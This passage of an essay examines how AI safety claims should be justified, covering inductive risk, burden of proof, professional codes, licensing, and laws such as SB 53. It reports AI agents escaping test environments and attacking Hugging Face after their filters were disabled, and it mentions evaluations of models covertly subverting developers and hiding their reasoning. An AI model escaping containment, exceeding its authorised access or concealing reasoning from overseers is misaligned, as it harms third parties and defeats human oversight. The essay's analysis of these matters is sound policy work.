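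The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that if OpenAI really did all this, it would be far ahead of current practice. But he wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it still would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries was the habit of listing risks. A long list can still omit the risk that matters, and a new technology has no decades of accident reports to check the list against. He also wanted a model's attempt to do something forbidden to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

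By November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and it has divided the question into four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
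- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- Investigators could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record would show only that nobody had noticed a problem.

### Inductive risk

Even a perfect safety case leaves open how safe is safe enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid such questions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how much certainty the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before dismissing the runaway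 chain reaction that Bethe ruled out.

Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. People might want to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals, so the scientist who tests the vaccine cannot choose one standard of evidence that suits everybody.

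Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, and so has judged the evidence for that hypothesis good enough. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability means accepting a hypothesis.

In AI, Jeffrey's advice suits public statements better than testing. A researcher on television can give her estimate, explain it and leave the decision to her audience. But a tester who reads 500 chatbot answers about poisons has to decide whether a vague answer counts as dangerous. Counting vague answers raises the failure rate she reports, but excluding them may miss a real danger. She makes a small value judgement each time, before she has any probability to report.

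Institutions deal with inductive risk by deciding which kind of mistake they would rather risk. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrows two examples from Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many people whose chest pain is harmless to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones, which is why the burden of proof is on the prosecution.

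### When a delay is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for deciding whether to delay the release of an AI system. Let *p* be the probability that releasing it now causes an accident, *L* the loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of delay. If the company releases the system now, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Suppose that a delay would let it remove the danger completely. It would then pay *C* for certain and lose nothing else, so delay is the better choice when

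*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a delay would do 1 unit of harm and the accident it would prevent would do 1,000, the delay is worthwhile when the risk of the accident is above 0.1 per cent. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent should still want the delay, even though she is 99.5 per cent sure that nothing will go wrong, because the expected harm from the accident is 5 units and the harm from the delay is 1.

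Someone who reassures the public in this situation has to show that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, while someone who warns the public has to show that it is above. One task can be much harder than the other. Suppose testers can run independent trials that closely resemble real use. To be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 trials without an accident, because a system with a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing that many without one. But a single accident in the first 50 trials would make them equally confident that the rate is above 0.1 per cent.

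The asymmetry assumes, among other things, that delay eliminates the risk. If delay only reduces the risk from *p* to *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*, so a delay that halves the risk is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.2 per cent. If a careful company waits and a careless rival releases a similar system first, the risk may increase, and then the delay is harmful however small *C* is.

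It also assumes that a warning does little harm. Suppose the pharmacists' model catches mistakes that would otherwise kill patients, and a false alarm leads hospitals to switch it off. If the harm from a false alarm is then 50 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5 per cent, and whoever gives the warning needs much stronger evidence. A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning. A warning therefore deserves a lower standard of evidence only when a mistaken delay would do much less harm than the accident.

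Finally, the rule works only if the probability is believable and the loss is limited. If *L* is the whole future of humanity, and someone values that at a trillion times the harm from delay, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it justifies waiting, even though nobody can tell a risk that small from zero. Someone else could imagine an equally unlikely way for the delay itself to end humanity, and the rule would not help anyone decide whether to wait.

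### Who has to prove what

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that people can worry about both. They also called it irresponsible for such an influential journal to dismiss the risk of doomsday as fearmongering. They argued that many leading scientists took the risk seriously, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule it out as confidently as so large a danger requires. They compared the editors' attitude to that of the NASA officials who scorned engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded.

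Neither man was neutral, since Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Connelly was its director. But they said they were not taking a side on whether the risk was real, and their argument about the burden of proof does not depend on who makes it.

They suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for acceptable risk. This number is hard to apply because AI has no obvious counterpart to a flight. Over a century, a limit of one in 10 million per year allows about a hundred times as much risk as a limit of one in 10 million per century. A limit of one in 10 million per chatbot conversation would allow far more still, because people have so many conversations. The number also doesn't reflect any harm from delay.

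Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", is about taking a risk seriously, which usually costs much less than delaying a product. If an investigation costs 0.01 and could prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile when the probability that it prevents the loss is above 0.001 per cent. The argument works well against refusing to discuss extinction, but someone who wants to halt the industry needs to show more because a halt costs more.

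Developers sometimes accept the burden of proof themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who forecast extinction from AI. They write that if they predicted an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the prediction seriously without evidence. They think people have forgotten this in the debate about AI and extinction. Governments that restrict the public's freedom, for instance by forbidding companies to publish their models, owe the public an explanation, which a probability without a justification does not provide.

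In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, from a theory or from personal judgement, and none of these works for extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to a takeover by superintelligent AI has happened, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different to provide a basis for an estimate. Scientists can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no theory supports a similar extrapolation there.

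That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's record may not show whether to trust his estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent. If an event's true probability is 0.1 per cent, the second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten. But the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the error, so on average his score is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 points, worse than the first forecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead on this score.

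This is a problem for the threshold rule, because everything in the example depended on whether the risk was above or below 0.1 per cent, and a forecaster's record is almost no evidence of accuracy in that range. In the best-known forecasting tournament on the subject, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on other questions) both put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 0.1 per cent. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, these estimates should not impress anyone, because the forecasters had no special knowledge and were speculating much as ordinary people do.

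They object to using such forecasts in public policy, but not in research or private decisions. Yet they also claim that restrictive policies "are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions would raise it. He agreed with them that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

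Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wants claims that someone could prove or disprove. She said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable to avoid becoming like religious arguments. Hubinger had just put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove him wrong. Only an extinction caused by AI could disprove the opposite claim, that AI will never cause one.

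Parts of such a claim are easier to test. Scripps News also asked how software could kill everyone, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much smarter system might trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, answered that the steps, their order and the temperature all have to be right, and that otherwise designing drugs would be easy. Biologists can investigate whether making such a virus is that difficult. But Xing concluded only that an attempt would more likely fail than succeed, and a disaster of this size calls for much stronger assurance than that.

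A forecast of extinction depends on several such steps. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) distinguishes the arrival of dangerous capabilities, their deployment, the defeat of safeguards and the death of everyone. Davila Montenegro asks forecasters to state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds. He also warns against multiplying guesses as if the steps were independent. Four steps that each have a 50 per cent chance have about a 6 per cent chance of all happening if they are independent, but a 50 per cent chance if one common cause makes them all succeed or fail together.

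Yudkowsky and Soares think experts would not disagree so much about how a machine works if their field were mature. Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for work that began the current era of AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the dangers and Yann LeCun dismisses them. The field's immaturity is not reassuring, as it usually would be, because AI companies can make more and more capable systems without understanding them. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not build a nuclear bomb.

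The immaturity of the field explains how an expert could be wrong to feel safe. It also makes it harder to be as sure of disaster as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could reply that one doesn't have to understand a machine to expect it to fail if success requires getting many things right the first time. That is a reasonable argument, but they would still have to show that AI is such a machine, and the field's immaturity does not show this. They advise readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves, which most members of the public cannot do.

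People can sometimes agree on what to do without settling these disagreements. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends promises of the form "if a model can do X, we must have safeguard Y in place". For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get it to do so. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever have this ability gives up little by agreeing. The two sides then have to agree on how to test for the ability, which is a more technical question than whether AI will end the world.

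### Objections to the demand for technical grounds

Someone can have excellent technical knowledge of a subject other than the one their claim is about. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement on questions in a field where they lack expertise. A standard example is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who made bold medical claims about vitamin C. Ballantyne also discusses questions that require knowledge of several fields, where nearly everyone trespasses on some part.

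Whether AI causes human extinction depends partly on what armies, regulators and voters do, and AI researchers' ability to predict how AI systems behave does not extend to these groups. This limit applies both to researchers who warn of extinction and to those who assure the public that governments will surely step in. Both can still speak publicly, but they should say which part of their opinion comes from their work, so that the audience can treat the rest as the view of an intelligent citizen.

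Value judgements also remain after the technical work is done. In the study where 272 experts rated developers' responsibility, they also judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Price and Connelly's limit was a million times lower. The gap exists partly because the two measured different things, as the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and partly because people choose how much danger to accept. Companies make such choices too, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticises their safety frameworks for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification.

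The demand for a technical basis can also silence people who have something important to report. A nurse may notice that a hospital's AI system keeps giving low priority to patients who turn out to be very ill. She cannot explain the mechanism, but it would be absurd to ignore her until she can. The people with access to the system are responsible for finding the cause. She would need more than this observation to support a claim that the whole technology was doomed.

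Even specialists may lack access to the evidence behind a safety claim. If critics have to supply the evidence while a company keeps its test results secret, the company can win the argument by saying nothing. It therefore makes sense to put more of the burden on whoever holds the evidence. Disclosure may still be incomplete. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

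Waiting for solid evidence can also be dangerous. Suppose a team has weak evidence that its model has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an accident in the coming year, and it would need the whole year to find out more. If an accident would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss from saying nothing is 5 units, while a pause that removes the danger would mean a loss of 1. The team should speak up now and admit how little it knows, for instance by saying that it has seen a fault twice and cannot explain it.

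Such caution can easily be lost when a claim reaches the public. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Davila Montenegro worried about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a predicted date.

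## What codes, licences and laws require of other professions and of AI researchers

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) permits members to publicly express technical opinions that are "founded upon knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject matter". This rule is probably the closest existing norm to the demand that statements about AI safety rest on technical grounds.

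### Engineers and doctors

The first duty in the NSPE code is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This duty outranks loyalty to an employer or client, and Whitbeck notes that engineering codes put public safety even above a client's confidentiality. If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. She may not make technical statements on behalf of people who pay her unless she names them and discloses her own interest.

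If an NSPE member who works for an AI company tells a newspaper that its chatbot could never help anyone make a poison, the code requires him to have studied the question and to say who pays him. A member who says the same chatbot will end civilisation needs equally good knowledge. But the requirement to know the subject is weaker than the demand for a technical basis, because an engineer who has that knowledge complies even if he states only his conclusion and gives other specialists nothing to check.

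NSPE can expel a member, but state licensing boards have stronger sanctions. They set their own conduct rules and can fine engineers or revoke their licences. Most American engineers are unlicensed, however, because states generally exempt people who design products for an employer. An engineer needs a licence to sign the plans for a public bridge but usually not to design washing machines for a manufacturer, and scientists at an AI company are more like the washing-machine designer.

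Many AI researchers come from academic research, which has had looser rules than engineering. Engineering codes forbid members to accept work beyond their competence, but Whitbeck observed in 2004 that researchers did not generally recognise such an obligation. The American Physical Society had no code of ethics until 1992, and its first code dealt only with how to conduct research.

A doctor's duties are mainly to one patient at a time. The law calls these duties fiduciary, meaning the doctor must put the patient's interests before her own. A doctor may not abandon a patient without finding a replacement because, as Whitbeck explains, the relationship itself helps people heal. An engineer may usually leave a project, and will never meet most of the people who use what she builds. AI researchers are closer to engineers in this respect.

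Medicine has much stronger enforcement. In the United States, a state board licenses only people who have a medical degree, have trained under supervision and have passed national examinations. Practising without a licence is a crime. Doctors must also meet a standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below this standard and thereby injured her. Other doctors normally testify about what the standard was, so the profession largely sets the standard for its own members.

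The American Medical Association's guidance for doctors who appear in the media is at least as demanding as the engineers' rule. It says that what they tell the public should be accurate, within their expertise and supported by valid scientific evidence. But rules of this kind are difficult to enforce. In 2022 California made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give patients false information about Covid-19 that contradicted the "contemporary scientific consensus". A federal judge found the phrase too vague and blocked enforcement against the doctors who had sued, and the state repealed the law the next year. A similar law about AI would be even harder to apply, because the field has no consensus on existential risk.

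Licensing can also silence people who are right. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticised the timing of yellow traffic lights and called himself an engineer. He had a degree in electrical engineering but no Oregon licence. A federal court ruled in 2018 that the state had violated his freedom of speech, and the Institute of Transportation Engineers later revised its guidance along the lines he had proposed. His argument had a technical basis because other specialists could check his calculations, but the board had looked at his credentials instead.

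### The computing codes

Three large societies have codes that apply to AI researchers who join them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted its code in January 2019. It adapted the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), often changing little more than "computing professional" to "AI professional". The IEEE, an engineering society with many members in computing, has a much shorter code.

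Because other people trust AI professionals, the AAAI code gives them a "special responsibility" to be objective and credible when they evaluate systems or testify about them, including to the public. The ACM code has the same clause for computing professionals. Both societies have therefore accepted, at least on paper, the claim that researchers have a special responsibility to the public. Both base it on trust rather than on the firmer fact that the public depends on researchers.

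AI professionals also have an "additional obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". A tester who twice sees an AI agent open an unauthorised connection would have to report it, even if she cannot explain it. If her managers do nothing, the code says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". She should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". She also has to respect confidentiality, though she may disclose confidential information to appropriate authorities if it is evidence of a breach of the law or the code. The code therefore supports a report to a manager or regulator more clearly than a warning on social media.

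AAAI also requires developers to reassess a system frequently as it evolves in use if nobody can reliably predict its future risks. Otherwise, the system "should not be deployed". This rule would be demanding for a company with a new chatbot, but it doesn't mention training or testing, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The IEEE code requires members to hold public safety paramount, as engineers must, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. It also requires them "to be honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". That would be a good rule for people who estimate the chance of human extinction. Hinton was honest about the uncertainty of his 10 per cent estimate, but it is unclear which data he based it on.

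| Profession | Duty to the public | Rule on public statements | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering (NSPE) | Public safety, health and welfare come first | Technical opinions require knowledge of the facts and competence; engineers must name anyone who pays for a statement | Expulsion; for licensed engineers, state boards can impose fines or revoke the licence |
| Medicine (American Medical Association and state law) | Mainly to the patient, with some duties to public health | Statements should be accurate, within the doctor's expertise and supported by valid evidence | Expulsion, loss of licence, damages for malpractice |
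| Computing (ACM) | The public good is the primary consideration; members must report signs of system risk | Evaluations and testimony must be objective and credible | Expulsion at most |
| Computing and engineering (IEEE) | Public safety, health and welfare come first; members must disclose dangers promptly | Claims and estimates must be honest, realistic and based on available data | Expulsion at most |
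| AI (AAAI) | As in ACM's code | As in ACM's code | Suspension or expulsion |

The rules in the second and third columns are similar in every row, but the sanctions differ. The AAAI code addresses students, "influencers" and anyone who uses AI in an impactful way, but the society can discipline only its members, and those it expels can keep working as before.

### Four differences from medicine

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asked whether AI could copy medicine's success with ethical principles. By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had converged on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics. He thought this agreement hid much disagreement, because everyone can sign a commitment to "fairness" when the word leaves open what they would have to do. He also doubted that principles would work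 as well in AI development as in medicine, because he saw four differences between the fields.

AI development lacks medicine's common aim, the patient's health, and the fiduciary duties that protect it. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, the employer that buys it and the applicants all want different things, and nobody has to put the applicants first. This is still true in late 2026, although Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against other people's interests and a stated public benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue directors who strike that balance badly.

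Doctors also have a long professional history, and many of their rules followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code came after the Nazi doctors' experiments. The United States tightened its rules on research with human subjects after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had been through no comparable moment. The Hugging Face attack may turn out to be one, but so far companies, legislators and courts have responded to it more visibly than the professional societies have. Whitbeck thought that the most valuable codes come from problems practitioners have faced. For AI, such a code might say that nobody may switch off an agent's safety filters for a test unless a second person is watching live. The AAAI code has no rule that specific.

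Mittelstadt's third difference was that medicine had proven methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and accreditation, and AI had none. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, in which one answer about responsibility was that "our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". The largest AI companies now test models for dangerous abilities and publish safety reports, and they have begun to write safety cases. This weakens Mittelstadt's point, but he asked for proven methods, and these are still experiments.

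The last difference Mittelstadt named was legal and professional accountability. For companies, this has changed more than the other differences, but it has hardly changed for individual researchers, who still need no licence and so have none to lose. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. An experiment with ACM's code also found no effect on software developers' decisions.

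### A licence that lets people refuse

Mittelstadt also suggested that governments license developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as police facial recognition. He found it odd that we license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. For example, programmers need no licence to write software that reads scans, a task for which radiologists need one.

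Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, are more optimistic about medicine as a template. They describe a developer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. A fairer version would perform worse, and her manager threatens to replace her if she insists on it. Society would be better off if every developer refused to build the unfair version, but each would risk their job by refusing. They call this a social dilemma and think guidelines will achieve little while it lasts.

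Their solution is a mandatory licence for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain a code, and a developer who broke the code could lose the licence. That threat would also protect a developer who refused to break the code, because her manager would know that any replacement was bound by it too. The proposal answers the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because it aims to stop all developers from doing it.

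How well a licence protects developers depends on how many people are still willing to do the work and how many people the employer can ask. Suppose that without licences one developer in five would build the unfair tool. An employer who asks ten developers, each deciding independently, has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one who will. If licences reduce the willing to one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. But an employer who can ask 500 people around the world still has a more than 99 per cent chance. A company can move a software project to another country much more easily than a hospital can have its patients treated by unlicensed doctors abroad. The licence would therefore protect developers best in work that very few people in the world can do, or if many countries adopted it together.

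Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test such a policy in a controlled trial, and that professional codes might matter less than they believe. They also acknowledge that it is hard to define an AI developer, since many people who work on AI systems already belong to another profession. They argue that people should work to change these obstacles rather than give up. That is fair, but nobody can enforce a mandatory licence without a legal definition of an AI developer. Corrêa and colleagues make the related complaint that there is currently nobody "on whom" to impose the standards.

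Licences also keep people out of a profession. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that medical licensing let doctors restrict competition and keep their own incomes high. Similar objections are common in the debate about AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. A licence for individual researchers could have a similar effect if today's leading laboratories wrote the examination. This is a good reason to let outsiders help design a licence, but whether the rules Amodei wants would make anyone safer doesn't depend on his motives.

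### The attempt to license software engineers

In 1998 the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a field in which it would issue licences. ACM opposed licensing. In 1999 its council concluded that too little was known about how to build reliable software for a licence to guarantee much, so licensing would give the public false assurance. In 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society to establish software engineering as a profession.

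The IEEE Computer Society carried on and helped create a national examination, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying first offered in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers, and the council discontinued it after April 2019.

The licence probably failed mainly because hardly anyone needed it, though ACM's opposition can't have helped. Most software engineers worked for companies, under the same exemption as the designer of washing machines, and few customers insisted on a licensed engineer's signature. A voluntary licence for AI researchers would probably fail for the same reason, which supports Strümke and colleagues' decision to make theirs mandatory.

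ACM's objection applies even more strongly to AI. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable agent stays inside its test environment, so no examination could show that a candidate knows how. But a licence can also certify conduct. It could show that the holder knows the rules for running dangerous tests and reporting faults, and will lose the right to work for breaking them. The licence that Strümke and colleagues propose mostly does this, which does not require a mature science. The public might still mistake it for a guarantee that the holder's systems are safe.

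### Whom the new laws bind

Whitbeck considered external regulation sometimes necessary but a poor substitute for responsible professionals. She knew that a surgeon should not leave instruments inside a patient, but she could not have told the surgeon how to operate. Recent AI laws address this lack of expertise partly by requiring companies to write their own safety procedures and follow them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about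 catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer that breaks this rule can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This is about as close as the law comes to a duty concerning statements about AI safety, but it is much narrower than the duty in the argument. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It also covers only what developers say about their own models and safeguards, so it does not apply to a professor who tells a radio audience that existential risk is nonsense without having read the arguments, or to a campaigner who exaggerates the danger.

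Under SB 53, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe if they have reasonable cause, and the developer may not retaliate against them. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. A colleague who trains the model and notices the same danger lacks this protection, although California's general law protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 does not require the employees it protects to report, as the AAAI code requires of its members without protecting them.

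The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties mainly on organisations, above all on providers, who put AI systems or models on the market, and on businesses and authorities that use them. The fine for banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the limit is 15 million euros or 3 per cent. A provider can be a single person, so a researcher who sold her own system could be liable as its seller, not as a researcher. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

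Illinois, through SB 315, and California, through a registry of auditors, have turned to outside audits, which also examine companies rather than individual researchers. Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires researchers, as researchers, to have technical grounds for their public statements. Ordinary law still applies to them. If a researcher's carelessness injures someone, the victim may be able to sue her personally, but will normally sue her employer, which is liable for what employees do at work and has more money.

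### The lawsuits over escaped agents

By late November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was using the term "loss-of-control lawsuits" for cases against AI companies. In the most prominent, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. CNA describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means unreasonably interfering with a right that the whole community shares, in this case public safety.

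According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), part of the case alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. If Bonta can prove the first allegation, a court could penalise a company for reassuring the public about safety without adequate grounds. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company had investigated the problem extensively, commissioned an independent report and strengthened its safeguards. He complained that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

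American courts have long been wary of the defence that everyone in an industry does the same. In 1932 a federal appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. That was a negligence case, and California is suing OpenAI on other grounds, so it does not settle their dispute. Malpractice law relies much more on what other practitioners usually do, so following common practice often protects a doctor but might not protect an AI company.

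The nonprofit LASST has also sued OpenAI, under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident. It alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict harmful cyber activity and then failed to supervise the agents carefully, and it rejects in advance the excuse that an AI did it.

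Such cases could help define acceptable practice in AI, as the standard of care does in medicine. Axios (2026) noted in March, writing about lawsuits over chatbots and violence, that judges may set de facto safety standards through their rulings. These standards would apply to companies, at least at first. California's suit is against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and it reportedly does not name the people who designed the test or who could have stopped it.

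### Learning from airports and power stations

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches. After resigning, he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* summarises the essay's main complaint, which is about OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", or releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson thought this had worked for chatbots but was too dangerous for agents that act in the world. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

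Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and may tick the wrong box, but other safeguards keep that mistake from causing a disaster. He said AI companies do not yet have this kind of infrastructure, and government could make it an expectation.

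Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who wants AI claims to be falsifiable, agrees that AI companies often ignore safety procedures from other industries. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she also rejects the common excuse that companies must keep outsiders away to protect their intellectual property. She notes that nuclear and aircraft manufacturers care about their intellectual property too, yet assessors get access to their systems.

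Redundancy works best when the layers fail for unrelated reasons. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 times, all three will fail together once in a million times. Independence may be a roughly correct assumption at an airport, where a tired mechanic does not make the next inspector tired. But if an AI agent is trying to escape, whatever ability gets it past one barrier may also get it past the next. If it always did, three layers would fail as often as one, once in 100 times. Robinson asked what would happen if a model became better at escaping from its container than people were at keeping it in. He concluded that developers would then have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing, a kind of reliance that airports and power stations have no experience with.

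Like Mittelstadt, who advises focusing less on individual misconduct and more on employers, he aims his proposal at companies. But the industries he admires also put duties on particular people. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft mechanics and can revoke their certificates for falsifying maintenance records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls. Both agencies license people for specific jobs, so neither has to decide who belongs to the profession of aviation or nuclear power.

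At AI companies, someone decides to switch off an agent's safety filters for a test, and someone signs the safety report before a launch. A government could require a licence for those jobs alone, without having to define who counts as an AI developer, and most AI researchers would never need one. Anyone who signed a false report could then lose the right to sign another. The licence would not affect a scientist who gives a careless answer on the radio. The heaviest professional penalty she could face would still be expulsion from a professional society, and she may not belong to one.

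## Four cases from other fields: recombinant DNA, missile defence, Challenger and L'Aquila

Biologists, software engineers, rocket engineers and seismologists have had to make claims about danger that the public could not check. Four disputes are well enough documented to show what people relied on, what technical reasons the experts gave, who would be harmed by a mistake and what changed afterwards.

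### Recombinant DNA

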